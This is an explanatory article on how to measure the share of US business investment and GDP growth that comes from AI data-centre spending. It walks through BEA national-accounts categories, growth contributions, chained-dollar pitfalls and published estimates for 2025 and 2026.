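# How Much of US Business Investment Growth Comes from AI Data Centres, and How to Measure It

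## How business investment and data centres appear in the national accounts

Since 2023 American companies have spent enough on data centres to affect the country's growth figures. These are large buildings full of computers on which firms train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Published estimates of how much this spending contributed to 2025 growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, range from almost nothing to more than nine-tenths. Much of that gap comes from measurement choices, such as which spending analysts count as AI and whether they subtract imported machines.

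Nearly all of these estimates start from the national accounts, the official statistics on output, spending and income. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), part of the Commerce Department, compiles the US accounts. It publishes its figures for each quarter three times, with an advance estimate about a month after the quarter ends, then a second and a third as better data arrive. The accounts have no line for AI. BEA sorts spending by what a company buys, regardless of its purpose, so servers used to train a chatbot and servers used to run a payroll go on the same line.

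### The spending identity

BEA adds up GDP from what people and organisations spend:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

Here C is consumer spending, I is private investment, G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. The equation subtracts imports because C, I and G include the foreign-made goods that Americans bought. It is an identity, true by definition, because everything the country makes is either bought or held in stock.

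Private investment consists of fixed investment and the change in inventories. Only the change in inventories, not their level, enters GDP (CME Group, 2024). A server that enters a wholesaler's warehouse counts as inventory investment. When a data-centre operator buys it, inventories fall and equipment investment rises.

Fixed investment consists of housing and private nonresidential fixed investment, or business investment for short. Business investment is company spending on assets that last more than a year. BEA divides it into structures (offices, factories, power stations, oil wells), equipment (computers, machine tools, aircraft) and intellectual property products (software, research and development, and artistic originals such as films).

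A data centre's electricity bill does not count as business investment. Electricity is an intermediate input, something a company uses up while making another product, and its value is already included in the price of whatever the company sells. Cloud computing that one business rents from another is also an intermediate input, because the renter is buying a service, but the owner's purchase of the machines counts as investment.

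### Real growth, annualised rates and contributions

Nominal figures are in the dollars people paid. Real figures remove price changes, which BEA does by dividing spending by a deflator, a price index for that kind of good. The gap can be sizeable for computers. FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, republishes BEA's series. In FRED's *Private fixed investment* series for computers and peripheral equipment, nominal spending in the first quarter of 2026 was 73.3% higher than a year before. Real spending, in FRED's *Real gross private domestic investment*, was up 65.4%. The difference comes from a price increase of about 5%, with the index in FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* rising from 102.65 to 107.76. Multiplying 1.654 by 1.05 gives 1.737, slightly above the nominal 1.733 because the nominal series comes from a BEA update one month older than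 the other two.

BEA expresses real quantities in "chained" dollars, with 2017 as the reference year. Chained figures for the parts don't add up exactly to the chained figure for the whole, so anyone calculating a component's share of GDP should use nominal dollars.

The headline growth rates are also annualised: they show how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace held for a full year. If output grows by a fraction q in a quarter, the annualised rate is (1 + q)⁴ − 1. *Unpacking a Datapalooza* (Wolfers, 2026) compares this to driving at 60 miles per hour for 15 minutes, which does not take anyone 60 miles. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that GDP grew 1.1% over the third quarter of 2026, which corresponds to the headline annualised rate of 4.3%.

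Converting quarterly growth to an annual rate produces very large numbers for a category as volatile as computers. Real investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 103.7% in the first quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment* series, but the increase over the three months was about 19.5%, not a doubling. Dollar spending rose by a similar proportion, from $186 billion to $223 billion, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment* data. Those dollar levels are also at annual rates, so the $326 billion for the last quarter of 2025 means that companies spent about $81 billion on computers in those three months.

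To see how much one component matters to the total, analysts use its contribution to growth, in percentage points:

contribution ≈ (component's share of the total) × (component's growth rate)

A component that makes up 2% of GDP and grows 20% in a year contributes 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth. If GDP grew 2%, the rest of the economy contributed the other 1.6 points. BEA's own calculation is more elaborate because the shares shift as prices change, but the simple version is usually close. The numbers in this example are close to the actual ones for information processing equipment, the BEA category that includes computers, communication equipment, medical instruments and photocopiers. It made up about 2% of GDP in 2025, and its official contribution to growth was 0.37 points, according to FRED's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product*. Its contribution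 was 0.09 points in 2024 and slightly negative in 2023.

The formula works for any total, so the same purchase can contribute little to GDP growth but a lot to business investment growth. An annualised growth rate gives an annualised contribution, and mixing quarterly and annualised figures can easily cause an error of about a factor of four.

### Where one data centre lands

Imagine a company that builds a data centre for $10 billion. The spending scatters across the accounts, roughly like this.

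| What the company pays for | BEA line | Part of business investment |
|---|---|---|
| The building | Data centers, under office structures | Structures |
| Servers and storage | Computers and peripheral equipment | Equipment |
| Switches and routers | Communication equipment, inside "other" information processing equipment | Equipment |
| Transformers, turbines, backup generators | Industrial equipment | Equipment |
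| A power plant to feed the site | Power structures | Structures |
| Software that runs on the machines | Software | Intellectual property products |
| Research by the company's own staff | Research and development | Intellectual property products |

The table excludes land because land isn't produced, so buying it adds nothing to GDP. BEA counts spending on a building as construction proceeds and spending on equipment around the time of purchase, so a data centre's construction spending can appear many months before its spending on servers.

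Until recently, the national accounts included data-centre buildings in the total for office structures without showing them separately. In September 2025, BEA (2025) announced that it would break them out, citing the sharp increase in construction. The new detail came with the annual update on September 25, which covered data back to the first quarter of 2020. BEA now divides office investment into two lines, "data centers" and "general, financial, and other", in its detailed structures tables (numbered 5.4). The data-centre line also has its own deflator, an equal-weighted average of the producer price indexes for industrial buildings and for warehouses, while ordinary offices keep the index for new office buildings.

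Analysts can now read spending on data-centre buildings directly from the national accounts, but not spending on the equipment and software inside them. The computers and peripheral equipment line combines data-centre servers with office laptops, and the software line combines AI tools with accounting packages. Analysts must therefore judge which lines to count, and much of the disagreement among published estimates comes from these choices.

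The breakdown of structures is also useful because the total can hide data centre construction. In its first estimate for the third quarter of 2025, BEA (2025) reported that investment in structures fell at a 6.3% annualised rate, during what was widely called a construction boom. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

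### The third quarter of 2026

The latest official estimate of US GDP is BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on November 25. Real GDP grew at a 4.3% annualised rate from July to September, revised up from 3.4% in the advance estimate, after growing 2.2% in the second quarter. In current dollars, which include price changes, growth was 6.2%. The sum of consumer spending and private fixed investment, which excludes trade, inventories and government, grew 5.8%.

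Business investment grew much faster than any of these. In the second estimate, it rose 16.1%, with equipment up 21.8% and intellectual property products up 13.6%, according to the Chinese-language news account *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026). The corresponding figures a year earlier, in BEA's first estimate for the third quarter of 2025, were 2.8%, 5.4% and 5.4%. The widely reported figures for more detailed categories come from the advance estimate of October 29.

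| Line | Real growth, Q3 2026, annualised | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 4.3% | Second |
| Business investment | 16.1% | Second |
| Equipment | 21.8% | Second |
| Information processing equipment | 37.4% | Advance |
| Industrial equipment | 24.7% | Advance |
| Intellectual property products | 13.6% | Second |
| Software | 9.6% | Advance |
| Research and development | 7.5% | Advance |

The 9.6% figure for software growth is out of date, because intellectual property products can't have grown 13.6% if software grew 9.6% and research 7.5%, unless film and television grew exceptionally fast. IANS reports that software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because BEA had revised producer-price data, so software growth in the second estimate must be well above 9.6%. EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026) gives December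 23 as the date of the third estimate, which could change all of these figures again.

The 37.4% figure needs more care because reporters applied it to two different categories. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, an Associated Press report, gave it as growth in information processing equipment. On the same day, Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, gave it for "computers and related equipment", which seems to mean the narrower line for computers and peripherals.

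The 37.4% figure almost certainly refers to information processing equipment as a whole, not to computers alone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market*, took the figure from Goldman Sachs's breakdown of BEA data and also assigned it to the broad category, which BEA's own release named as leading the rise in equipment. Lichtenberg then described the category as the computers and peripherals going into the AI build-out, which may be how the two labels get confused. Past growth rates also support the broad reading. Over the four quarters of 2025, computer investment grew at annualised rates of 103.7%, 61.7%, 46.6% and 80.0%, while FRED's *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment* series for information processing equipment as a whole grew at 62.7%, 11.7%, 8.8% and 36.1%. Computers grew faster than the broad category every quarter, by between 38 and 50 points,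 so a broad figure of 37.4% fits the pattern and probably means that computers alone grew a good deal faster.

Readers can check this in BEA's interactive tables, where the real growth rate has the account code Y034RL for the broad line and B935RL for the computer line. This takes more effort than it used to because BEA stopped issuing PDF and Excel tables with its GDP releases in April 2026 and now directs readers to the interactive ones (BEA, 2026).

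The contribution to GDP growth depends on whether a growth rate refers to computers or to all information processing equipment, because the two categories differ so much in size. In late 2025, when GDP was roughly $31 trillion, computers were about 1% of GDP and information processing equipment about 2.2%. Growth of 37.4% in the broad category adds about 0.8 percentage points to annualised GDP growth, compared with about 0.4 points for the same rate in computers alone.

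Here are those dollar levels through 2025, in billions at annual rates. The computer row uses the FRED series above. The rest of information processing equipment also comes from FRED, as does the total, which is the series *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*. Software is the total minus the other rows.

| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
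| Computers and peripheral equipment | 223 | 254 | 281 | 326 |
| Other information processing equipment | 362 | 353 | 349 | 359 |
| Software | 726 | 746 | 766 | 781 |
| Total | 1,311 | 1,352 | 1,396 | 1,466 |

Spending on computers rose 73.3% over the year to about $386 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the total reached $1,562 billion. Computers were the smallest of the three categories all year but accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in the total. Spending on the other equipment hardly changed.

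All of this is spending by buyers in the United States, and it includes many imported machines. According to Lichtenberg, BEA built its advance estimate of information processing equipment mainly from import data, and net trade subtracted 3.3 percentage points from annualised GDP growth in that estimate. Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) uses the second estimate to compare third-quarter investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. Their contributions to GDP growth were about equal in size and opposite in sign.

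## Deciding what the share is a share of

When someone writes that a percentage of growth is "attributable" to AI, they may be answering any of three questions. How much of the growth in business investment came from AI-related spending? How many percentage points did that spending contribute to GDP growth? How much faster did the economy grow than it would have without the AI boom?

Anyone with BEA's tables and a list of which lines to count can answer the questions about business investment and GDP growth. Comparing the economy to one without the boom is harder because it depends on what people and companies would have done instead, which no statistical agency records.

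### An invented economy

Imagine an economy with a GDP of $1,000 billion, stable prices and no imports. The last column is a guess at how its second year would have gone without an AI boom.

| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 without the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment | 20 | 28 | 22 |
| Other business investment | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Everything else | 900 | 910 | 912 |
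| GDP | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,018 |

AI-related investment rose by $8 billion and total business investment by $10 billion, so AI accounts for 80% of the growth in business investment. GDP rose by $20 billion, or 2%, from $1,000 billion. AI-related investment contributed 0.8 percentage points of that growth (8 ÷ 1,000), or 40%.

Without the boom, companies would still have bought some of this equipment, so AI-related investment would have risen by $2 billion instead of $8 billion. Builders, electricity and loans would also have been cheaper without the boom's demand for them, so everyone else would have spent $4 billion more. GDP would have been $2 billion lower than it was. On this guess, the boom added 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth, a tenth of the total.

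A journalist could therefore write that AI explains 80%, 40% or 10% of growth, and the arithmetic would be correct each time. The 10% is the least certain, since nobody can observe the values in the last column, but it's probably closest to what people mean when they say that AI is driving the economy.

### Furman's 92%

The best-known estimate for 2025 came from Harvard economist Jason Furman, who posted it on X on September 27. According to Lichtenberg's *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (2025), Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Without those two categories, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%.

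Two days earlier, BEA had released *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2025). Subtracting figures in one of its tables gives the same 92% and 0.1%.

| Billions of chained (2017) dollars, annual rates | Q4 2024 | Q2 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment | 530.2 | 615.6 | 85.4 |
| Software | 780.1 | 863.8 | 83.7 |
| GDP | 23,586.5 | 23,771.0 | 184.5 |
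| GDP minus the two lines | 22,276.2 | 22,291.6 | 15.4 |

The two lines together grew by 169.1, which is 92% of the 184.5 growth in GDP. The rest of GDP grew by 15.4, or 0.07% over two quarters, about 0.1% a year.

But a note under that table warns against calculating contributions this way. Chained dollars scale every good to its 2017 price. Since then, the general price level has risen by about 28%, while software prices have fallen by about 14% and information processing equipment prices have barely changed. As a result, the two lines made up 6.2% of GDP in chained dollars in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 4.4% in current dollars. The method makes AI-related investment look about 1.4 times as important as it was.

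BEA publishes the actual contributions to GDP growth in a separate table. Information processing equipment and software together added 1.30 percentage points to annualised GDP growth in the first quarter and 0.80 in the second, an average of 1.05. GDP grew at about 1.6% over the half-year, so their share of that growth was about two-thirds.

The investment research firm Evercore ISI reached a similar figure, 70%, for the same period, according to Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. Both figures are gross, meaning they include imported equipment. After subtracting that equipment, the three Bank of Italy economists put the average share of GDP growth at around 20% over the first nine months of 2025. They also describe Furman's 92% as a share of the increase in "demand", which is a different total from GDP.

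Furman thought the economy would still have grown without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown more. Furman guessed that, "in very rough terms", this extra growth might have replaced about half of what the boom added. On Furman's own numbers, the two categories added about 1.5 points to growth of 1.6%, so growth without the boom would have been 0.8% or 0.9%. Using BEA's 1.05 points instead, it would have been about 1%. Either way, the 0.1% is how much the rest of the economy grew while the boom was happening.

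### Why shares of growth are unstable

Suppose AI-related investment contributes A percentage points to growth and the rest of the economy contributes R. Then

AI's share of growth = A ÷ (A + R)

Most of the problems arise because R can be negative. In the invented economy, AI-related investment can rise by the same $8 billion whether the rest of the economy does better or worse.

| Change in the rest of the economy | GDP growth | AI's share of growth |
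|---|---|---|
| +$12 billion | 2.0% | 40% |
| None | 0.8% | 100% |
| −$4 billion | 0.4% | 200% |
| −$7 billion | 0.1% | 800% |
| −$10 billion | −0.2% | −400% |

The AI boom is the same in all five rows. The share passes 100% once the rest of the economy shrinks, and it can take almost any value as total growth gets close to zero.

The share of GDP growth also swung widely in 2025. GDP fell at a 0.6% rate in the first quarter, so the 1.30 points from information processing equipment and software were about −200% of growth, which is meaningless. The share was 21% in the second quarter, when GDP grew 3.8%. GDP then grew 4.4% in the third quarter and 0.5% in the fourth, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). The two categories added only about 0.2 points in the third quarter, or 5% of growth. In the fourth quarter,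 the same 0.2 points would have been about 40% of growth.

Shares of investment growth have the same problem. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that the two categories added 7.6, 4.5 and 1.3 percentage points to growth in private fixed investment in the first three quarters of 2025, when total growth was 7.1%, 4.4% and 1.0%. Their shares of growth were therefore 107%, 102% and 130%. The share was highest in the third quarter, even though technology investment contributed least then, because housing and business structures were shrinking and little else was growing.

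Shares of different components can also add up to more than 100%, so a large share for AI does not mean that little else grew. In BEA's September 2025 figures, consumer spending contributed 0.42 points in the first quarter and 1.68 in the second. That also averages 1.05, so it accounted for two-thirds of growth as well. Falling inventories, housing, business structures and government spending subtracted from growth.

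### What the other early claims divided by

Like Furman, J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the research firm Renaissance Macro, and Panday and Gruenwald of S&P Global said that AI dominated growth in the first half of 2025, but they compared AI spending with different things.

| Claim | Spending counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan Asset Management: 1.1 points | "AI-related capital expenditures" | Nothing; it is a contribution to GDP growth |
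| Renaissance Macro: more than consumers | Information processing equipment and software | Consumer spending's contribution to GDP growth |
| Panday and Gruenwald: 80% | Those two lines plus research and development, and data-centre and power construction | Growth in final private domestic demand |

J.P. Morgan wrote that AI spending contributed "1.1%" to GDP growth, meaning 1.1 percentage points, not 1.1% of the growth. The figure matches BEA's estimate of August 28, 2025, in which information processing equipment and software contributed an average of 1.09 points over the two quarters. BEA then put GDP growth for the half-year at about 1.4%, so J.P. Morgan's figure was equivalent to a share of nearly 80%. A month later BEA revised growth up to about 1.6%, and the share fell to two-thirds, although the spending's contribution had hardly changed. Around the same time, Lisa Shallet of Morgan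 Stanley Wealth Management estimated the contribution at roughly 100 basis points, or one percentage point.

Renaissance Macro posted its comparison on July 30, 2025, the day BEA published its first estimate for the second quarter. *Spending on AI data centers is so massive* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reproduces the post's claim that AI capex "has added more to GDP growth than consumers' spending". This was true at the time, since in BEA's first estimate the two investment lines averaged 0.96 points and consumer spending 0.65. BEA later found that households had spent more on services than it first thought, and in the September figures the two contributions were tied.

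The claim was also easy to misstate, since consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of GDP and the two investment lines about 4%. Fortune amended the headline on Lichtenberg's article to clarify that data-centre spending had passed consumer spending as a share of GDP growth. The article still refers to the "dollar value" contributed, which is also wrong. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, consumer spending rose by $439 billion at an annual rate and the two investment lines by $125 billion. Consumer spending grew by less than the two investment lines only after adjusting for price increases, which were much larger for what households bought.

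Panday and Gruenwald's 80% uses a different denominator, final private domestic demand, which is the sum of consumer spending and private fixed investment. There was good reason to choose it in 2025, because imports jumped early in the year, partly as companies tried to get ahead of tariffs, and then collapsed. These swings subtracted 4.70 points from GDP growth in the first quarter and added 5.03 in the second. Final private domestic demand was much steadier, growing 1.9% and then 2.9% in BEA's September figures.

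But this total includes imported goods in full, so 80% of its growth is not 80% of GDP growth. Panday and Gruenwald say the link to GDP isn't straightforward when so much of the hardware is imported. Their estimate also looks high on the later data. Information processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed about 1.14 of the 2.04 points that consumer spending and fixed investment added to growth, or 56%. Including data-centre and power construction would raise that share, though probably not by much. J.P. Morgan put data-centre construction at a $40 billion annual rate in June 2025, up $9 billion in a year, which is small relative to a $30 trillion economy. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* repeated the 80% in December, more than two months after the revision.

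In the same S&P Global article, Panday and Gruenwald also estimate that US GDP was about 0.5 percentage points larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been if this spending had followed its 2011–2022 trend. Two people could cite these economists, one for the 80% and the other for the 0.5 points, and appear to disagree.

### Quoting a share

Estimates from one forecaster can look contradictory for the same reason. In August 2025, Samuel Tombs and Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated that AI spending had added half a point to first-half growth, raising it from 0.6% to 1.1%, as Fortune (2025) reported. That is 45% of growth. By February 2026, Pantheon was attributing nearly a fifth of growth to AI capex, according to Edwards (2026), in *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks (like Nvidia)*. The share fell by more than half mostly because total growth was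 higher. The February figure was a share of a 2.2% increase over a full year, so AI's contribution was a little over 0.4 points, compared with 0.5 before.

A contribution in percentage points avoids much of this, since it doesn't rise just because the rest of the economy has a bad quarter. For the first quarter of 2026, Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI investment added about 0.73 points to annualised growth of 2.1%, even with the drag from imported parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Readers can calculate that this is 35% of growth and recalculate it if BEA revises the 2.1%, which they can't do if a headline gives only the 35%. To judge a percentage of growth, they need to know its denominator and the period it covers.

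## Choosing which spending to count, and the resulting share of business investment growth

In 2025, computers accounted for 44% of the growth in US business investment, measured in current dollars. Adding the rest of information processing equipment raises the share to 53%, and adding software raises it to 75%. The shares are higher after adjusting for inflation, at about 59% for computers, 65% for all information processing equipment, and around 90% with software over the first three quarters of the year. Which figure is closest to AI's share depends mostly on how much of the software spending is for AI.

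All of these percentages use whole BEA lines. A broad line includes purchases unrelated to AI, while a narrow one omits AI spending that BEA records elsewhere. Including ordinary spending distorts a growth calculation only if that spending is itself growing or shrinking, because purchases that companies repeat at the same cost every year raise the level of investment but add nothing to its growth.

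### The candidate lines

The narrowest sensible choice is the category "computers and peripheral equipment", which includes servers, the largest single cost of a data centre. It also includes office laptops, printers and the servers of banks and hospitals, but spending in the category hardly grew for most of this century. The annual rate was $98 billion in early 2000 and $100 billion in early 2017, according to FRED. It was $155 billion at the end of 2022 and $406 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 60% higher than a year before. Analysts can subtract an allowance for ordinary purchases, but office laptops can't explain much of the recent rise.

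Counting only computers leaves out the switches and routers that connect the servers, which BEA classes as communication equipment. The easiest way to include them is to count all information processing equipment, which also brings in medical instruments and photocopiers. Using this broader category made little difference in 2025. Spending on information processing equipment other than computers rose by $29 billion, and all of the rise came in the first quarter, when importers were hurrying to beat tariffs. According to FRED, this spending fell in the next two quarters, a pattern that does not suggest an AI boom.

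Spending on data-centre structures is the cleanest category to count because it covers only data centres, though not all of them run AI. It is also small. Advisor Perspectives (2025) put it at an annual rate of about $41 billion in July 2025, less than 5% of private construction other than housing. The same article's estimate that the past year's increase added roughly 0.1% of GDP looks too high, because the whole $41 billion was only about 0.13% of GDP, and J.P. Morgan's figure for the increase, $9 billion, was about 0.03%. A $9 billion increase would add around three percentage points to AI's share of business investment growth.

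BEA's figure for data-centre buildings seems low given what a data centre costs to build. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), estimates that an AI campus drawing 200 megawatts of power costs about $8.2 billion, with about two-thirds going to computing equipment and one-third to the property and its power supply. If companies had spent in those proportions on all $281 billion of computers they bought in the third quarter of 2025, they would also have spent $140 billion on buildings and power equipment. BEA's figure for data-centre buildings was less than a third of that $140 billion.

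Some of the gap arises because many of the computers went to offices or existing data centres. Much of the rest is spending that BEA records under industrial equipment and power structures, so adding only the data-centre line to computers still misses a good part of what a new site costs.

Including power facilities captures some of that missing spending but also brings in plants and transmission lines that serve homes and factories. The accounts don't show which customers a new gas turbine is for. Panday and Gruenwald counted power construction anyway, as did Menzie Chinn in Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026). Chinn had to draw straight lines between annual figures for data centres and power structures, so the quarterly movements in that part of the series are only estimates. Later the same month, Chinn's Econbrowser comparison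 of AI investment with AI imports used only computers and software. Chinn notes that it leaves out data-centre and power-station construction, the part of the boom for which American suppliers are easiest to find.

Software is the hardest category to decide on because it is so large. At $782 billion in the last quarter of 2025, it was 18% of business investment, more than all information processing equipment. It includes the programs that run AI models and the products companies build on them, but also payroll systems, video games and accounting packages. Software investment was growing before the AI boom, so counting all of it credits AI with growth that would have happened anyway. Leaving it all out assumes that the boom added nothing to software investment. BEA also estimates much of this spending from what companies pay their own programmers, which makes it less certain than spending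 on servers.

Research and development has the same problem, but worse. AI companies spend heavily on research, but so do drug makers and aircraft manufacturers. In the first half of 2025, research added about 0.09 percentage points to annualised GDP growth, information processing equipment and software added 1.05 points, and business investment as a whole added about 1.1 points. Including research would therefore raise the "AI-related" share of real business investment growth in that half-year from a little over 90% to roughly 100%, but it would also count drug trials as AI-related investment.

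### The share in 2025

The total for the last quarter of 2025 comes from BEA's *Private Nonresidential Fixed Investment*. The total for the last quarter of 2024 is real investment from BEA's *Real Private Nonresidential Fixed Investment* multiplied by the price index in BEA's *Real private fixed investment*. The components, including software, come from FRED. Dollar figures are in billions at annual rates.

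| | Q4 2024 | Q4 2025 | Increase | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripheral equipment | 186 | 325 | 139 | 44% |
| Other information processing equipment | 331 | 359 | 29 | 9% |
| Software | 710 | 782 | 71 | 22% |
| All three | 1,227 | 1,466 | 239 | 75% |
| All other business investment | 2,820 | 2,898 | 79 | 25% |
| Business investment | 4,047 | 4,364 | 318 | 100% |

Spending on computers was less than 5% of business investment at the start of the year but accounted for 44% of its growth. Software spending started almost four times as large and grew by half as many dollars.

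Comparing the average for 2025 with the average for 2024 gives a share of about 80% instead of 75%. On that basis, spending on information processing equipment and software rose by $187 billion, according to FRED. BEA's 4.2% real growth in business investment for the year, which TrendForce's *United States* (2026) republishes, and a price rise of 1.5% imply that total business investment rose by about $232 billion. Both shares are correct, so anyone quoting a share "for 2025" should say whether it compares fourth quarters or whole years.

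For real growth, the contribution formula multiplies each component's share of business investment at the start of the year by its real growth:

- Computers: 4.6% × 71.7% = 3.3 points
- All information processing equipment: 12.8% × 28.1% = 3.6 points

Real business investment grew 5.6% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, so computers account for about 59% of the growth and all information processing equipment for about 65%. The 71.7% growth in computers is from FRED, and the 28.1% growth in information processing equipment comes from compounding the four quarterly growth rates for 2025.

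The same method gives a much higher share once software is included. From the last quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, information processing equipment and software grew 14.6% in real terms and contributed 4.4 of the 4.9 percentage points of growth in business investment, or 90%. In current dollars, their share was 68%. The two shares differ because prices for information processing equipment and software fell 0.8% over the period, according to FRED, while the price index for business investment as a whole rose 1.1%. Dollar figures therefore understate the growth in companies' purchases of servers and software and overstate the growth in everything else.

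I would use the real share to describe what happened to the quantity of investment and the dollar share to describe where companies' money went. Most published estimates are of the real share.

### The share in 2026

Business investment rose by $347 billion in the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026. Computers account for 46% of that increase, and information processing equipment and software together account for 72%. These shares are close to those for 2025, though this period excludes the jump in computer spending at the start of that year. In real terms, computers contributed about 64% of the growth, with the total adjusted for prices using BEA's *Gross private domestic investment*.

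Wiseman reported that, in BEA's advance estimate for the third quarter of 2026, business investment grew 12.7%, information processing equipment 37.4% and software 9.6%. At the end of 2025, information processing equipment made up 15.7% of business investment and software 17.9%. Multiplying these shares by the growth rates gives 5.9 percentage points from the equipment and 1.7 from software, or roughly 60% of business investment growth. The true share was probably nearer two-thirds, since information processing equipment had become a larger part of business investment by the third quarter.

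BEA's second estimate raised growth in business investment to 16.1%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, links the upward revision to the AI build-out and software, so the share is unlikely to have fallen much. BEA has also revised its 2025 figures, so the exact shares for that year will change. For example, Brown's chart shows GDP growing at a 0.1% rate in the first quarter of 2025, while earlier data showed it shrinking at 0.6%.

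The evidence is firmer for equipment alone. On November 2, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent posted that equipment investment had grown at an annualised 16.6% so far that year, the strongest first three quarters in sixteen years. He credited trade policy, tax rules and entrepreneurs. *Said equipment investment hit a record, growing 16.6% a year*, from Inside the Suits, a website that compares officials' statements with public records, confirmed the number from BEA's data file and examined which equipment companies had bought. Spending on equipment rose by $297 billion between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and information processing equipment accounted for $214 billion of that, or 72%.

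Computers account for only part of the $214 billion. Inside the Suits calculates that real spending on them grew 38% a year over those three quarters. After allowing for higher prices, that is an increase of perhaps $120 billion to $130 billion. The remaining $90 billion or so came from communication equipment and the rest of the category, and is about three times what those goods added in all of 2025. These figures also suggest that computers were no longer growing much faster than the broad category, as they had throughout 2025, so the 37.4% figure for the third quarter may not hide much faster growth in computers after all.

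Counting only computers would have captured 83% of the increase in spending on information processing equipment in 2025, but would capture less than two-thirds in 2026. A list of categories that worked well in one year can miss a growing part of the boom in the next, so I would count all information processing equipment from 2026 on, even though that includes photocopiers.

### What happened to all other business investment

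Business investment outside information processing equipment and software was $79 billion higher at the end of 2025 than a year before, an increase of 2.8%. Most of the increase came from higher prices. Real spending in these other categories grew by less than 1% over the first three quarters of the year.

Structures were the weakest part of business investment, falling by nearly 6% in real terms during 2025 even though they include data centres, according to BEA's *Real private fixed investment in new structures*. BEA's "other equipment" line, which includes farm machinery and furniture, went from a 10.7% annualised fall in the second quarter to a 13.5% rise in the third, according to FRED, and ended the year almost exactly where it began.

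The weakness continued into 2026. In October, Baker wrote that real spending on equipment other than computers and related goods had barely risen in two years. Chinn, writing in Econbrowser, removed information processing equipment, software, data centres and power structures from business investment and found that the rest was below its recent peak in the third quarter, while the AI-related part kept climbing despite high interest rates. Baker thinks AI is crowding out other projects by taking their construction workers and chips, though some of those projects might have stalled even without the boom.

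"All other" investment also includes some AI spending. Industrial equipment grew 24.7% in the third quarter of 2026, and some of it was probably transformers and generators for data centres. If AI investment is defined by a narrow list of categories, those purchases look like a recovery in ordinary manufacturing equipment.

### Starting from companies instead of categories

Kalyani and Li (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of St. Louis and San Francisco, study the question from the companies' side in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, but begin with the national accounts. Information processing equipment, software and data-centre construction made up a third of business investment in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1947. Data centres alone made up only 1%.

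This third is a share of the level of investment, not of its growth. The categories can be a third of the total and still produce three-quarters of its growth, because the other two-thirds hardly grew. Headlines that AI is "a third of business investment" and that it drives most of the growth can therefore both be true.

Since the accounts don't identify AI spending, Kalyani and Li looked for companies that were enthusiastic about AI. They searched transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss quarterly results with investors, for sentences containing phrases such as "neural network", "machine learning" and "ChatGPT". They counted the positive words in those sentences, subtracted the negative ones, and divided by the number of sentences in the whole call. A company scores highly if its executives talk about AI often and positively.

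Kalyani and Li call a firm "AI positive" in a given quarter if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for 2012 through the third quarter of 2025. Almost no listed firms met that test in 2016, and nearly a quarter did by late 2025. Kalyani and Li then matched the firms to their reported capex and research spending. Listed firms account for about 60% of business investment, and their spending closely tracks the national total.

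In the first three quarters of 2025, investment by AI-positive firms grew about 25 percentage points faster than investment by other firms. AI-positive firms accounted for all of the growth in listed companies' capex since early 2024, while other firms' combined capex fell slightly. The largest AI-positive firms (those in the top 1% of all firms by assets) contributed 10 of the 11 percentage points of capex growth in 2025 and 7 of the 8 percentage points of growth in research spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta accounted for most of this growth.

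An obvious weakness of the method is that it counts everything an AI-positive company buys. Apple and Tesla are on the list, and a Tesla car plant or an Amazon warehouse would count in full. Companies also report capex worldwide, so some of the spending took place outside the United States. A company's enthusiasm about AI on a call also doesn't prove that AI caused its investment.

For the four firms that dominate the result, though, what the companies told investors is better evidence than tone of voice. Amazon said that its $34.2 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2025 went mainly to its cloud business, to support demand for AI and its core services. Alphabet said that the vast majority of its $24 billion of capex went on technical infrastructure, with about 60% of that spent on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment.

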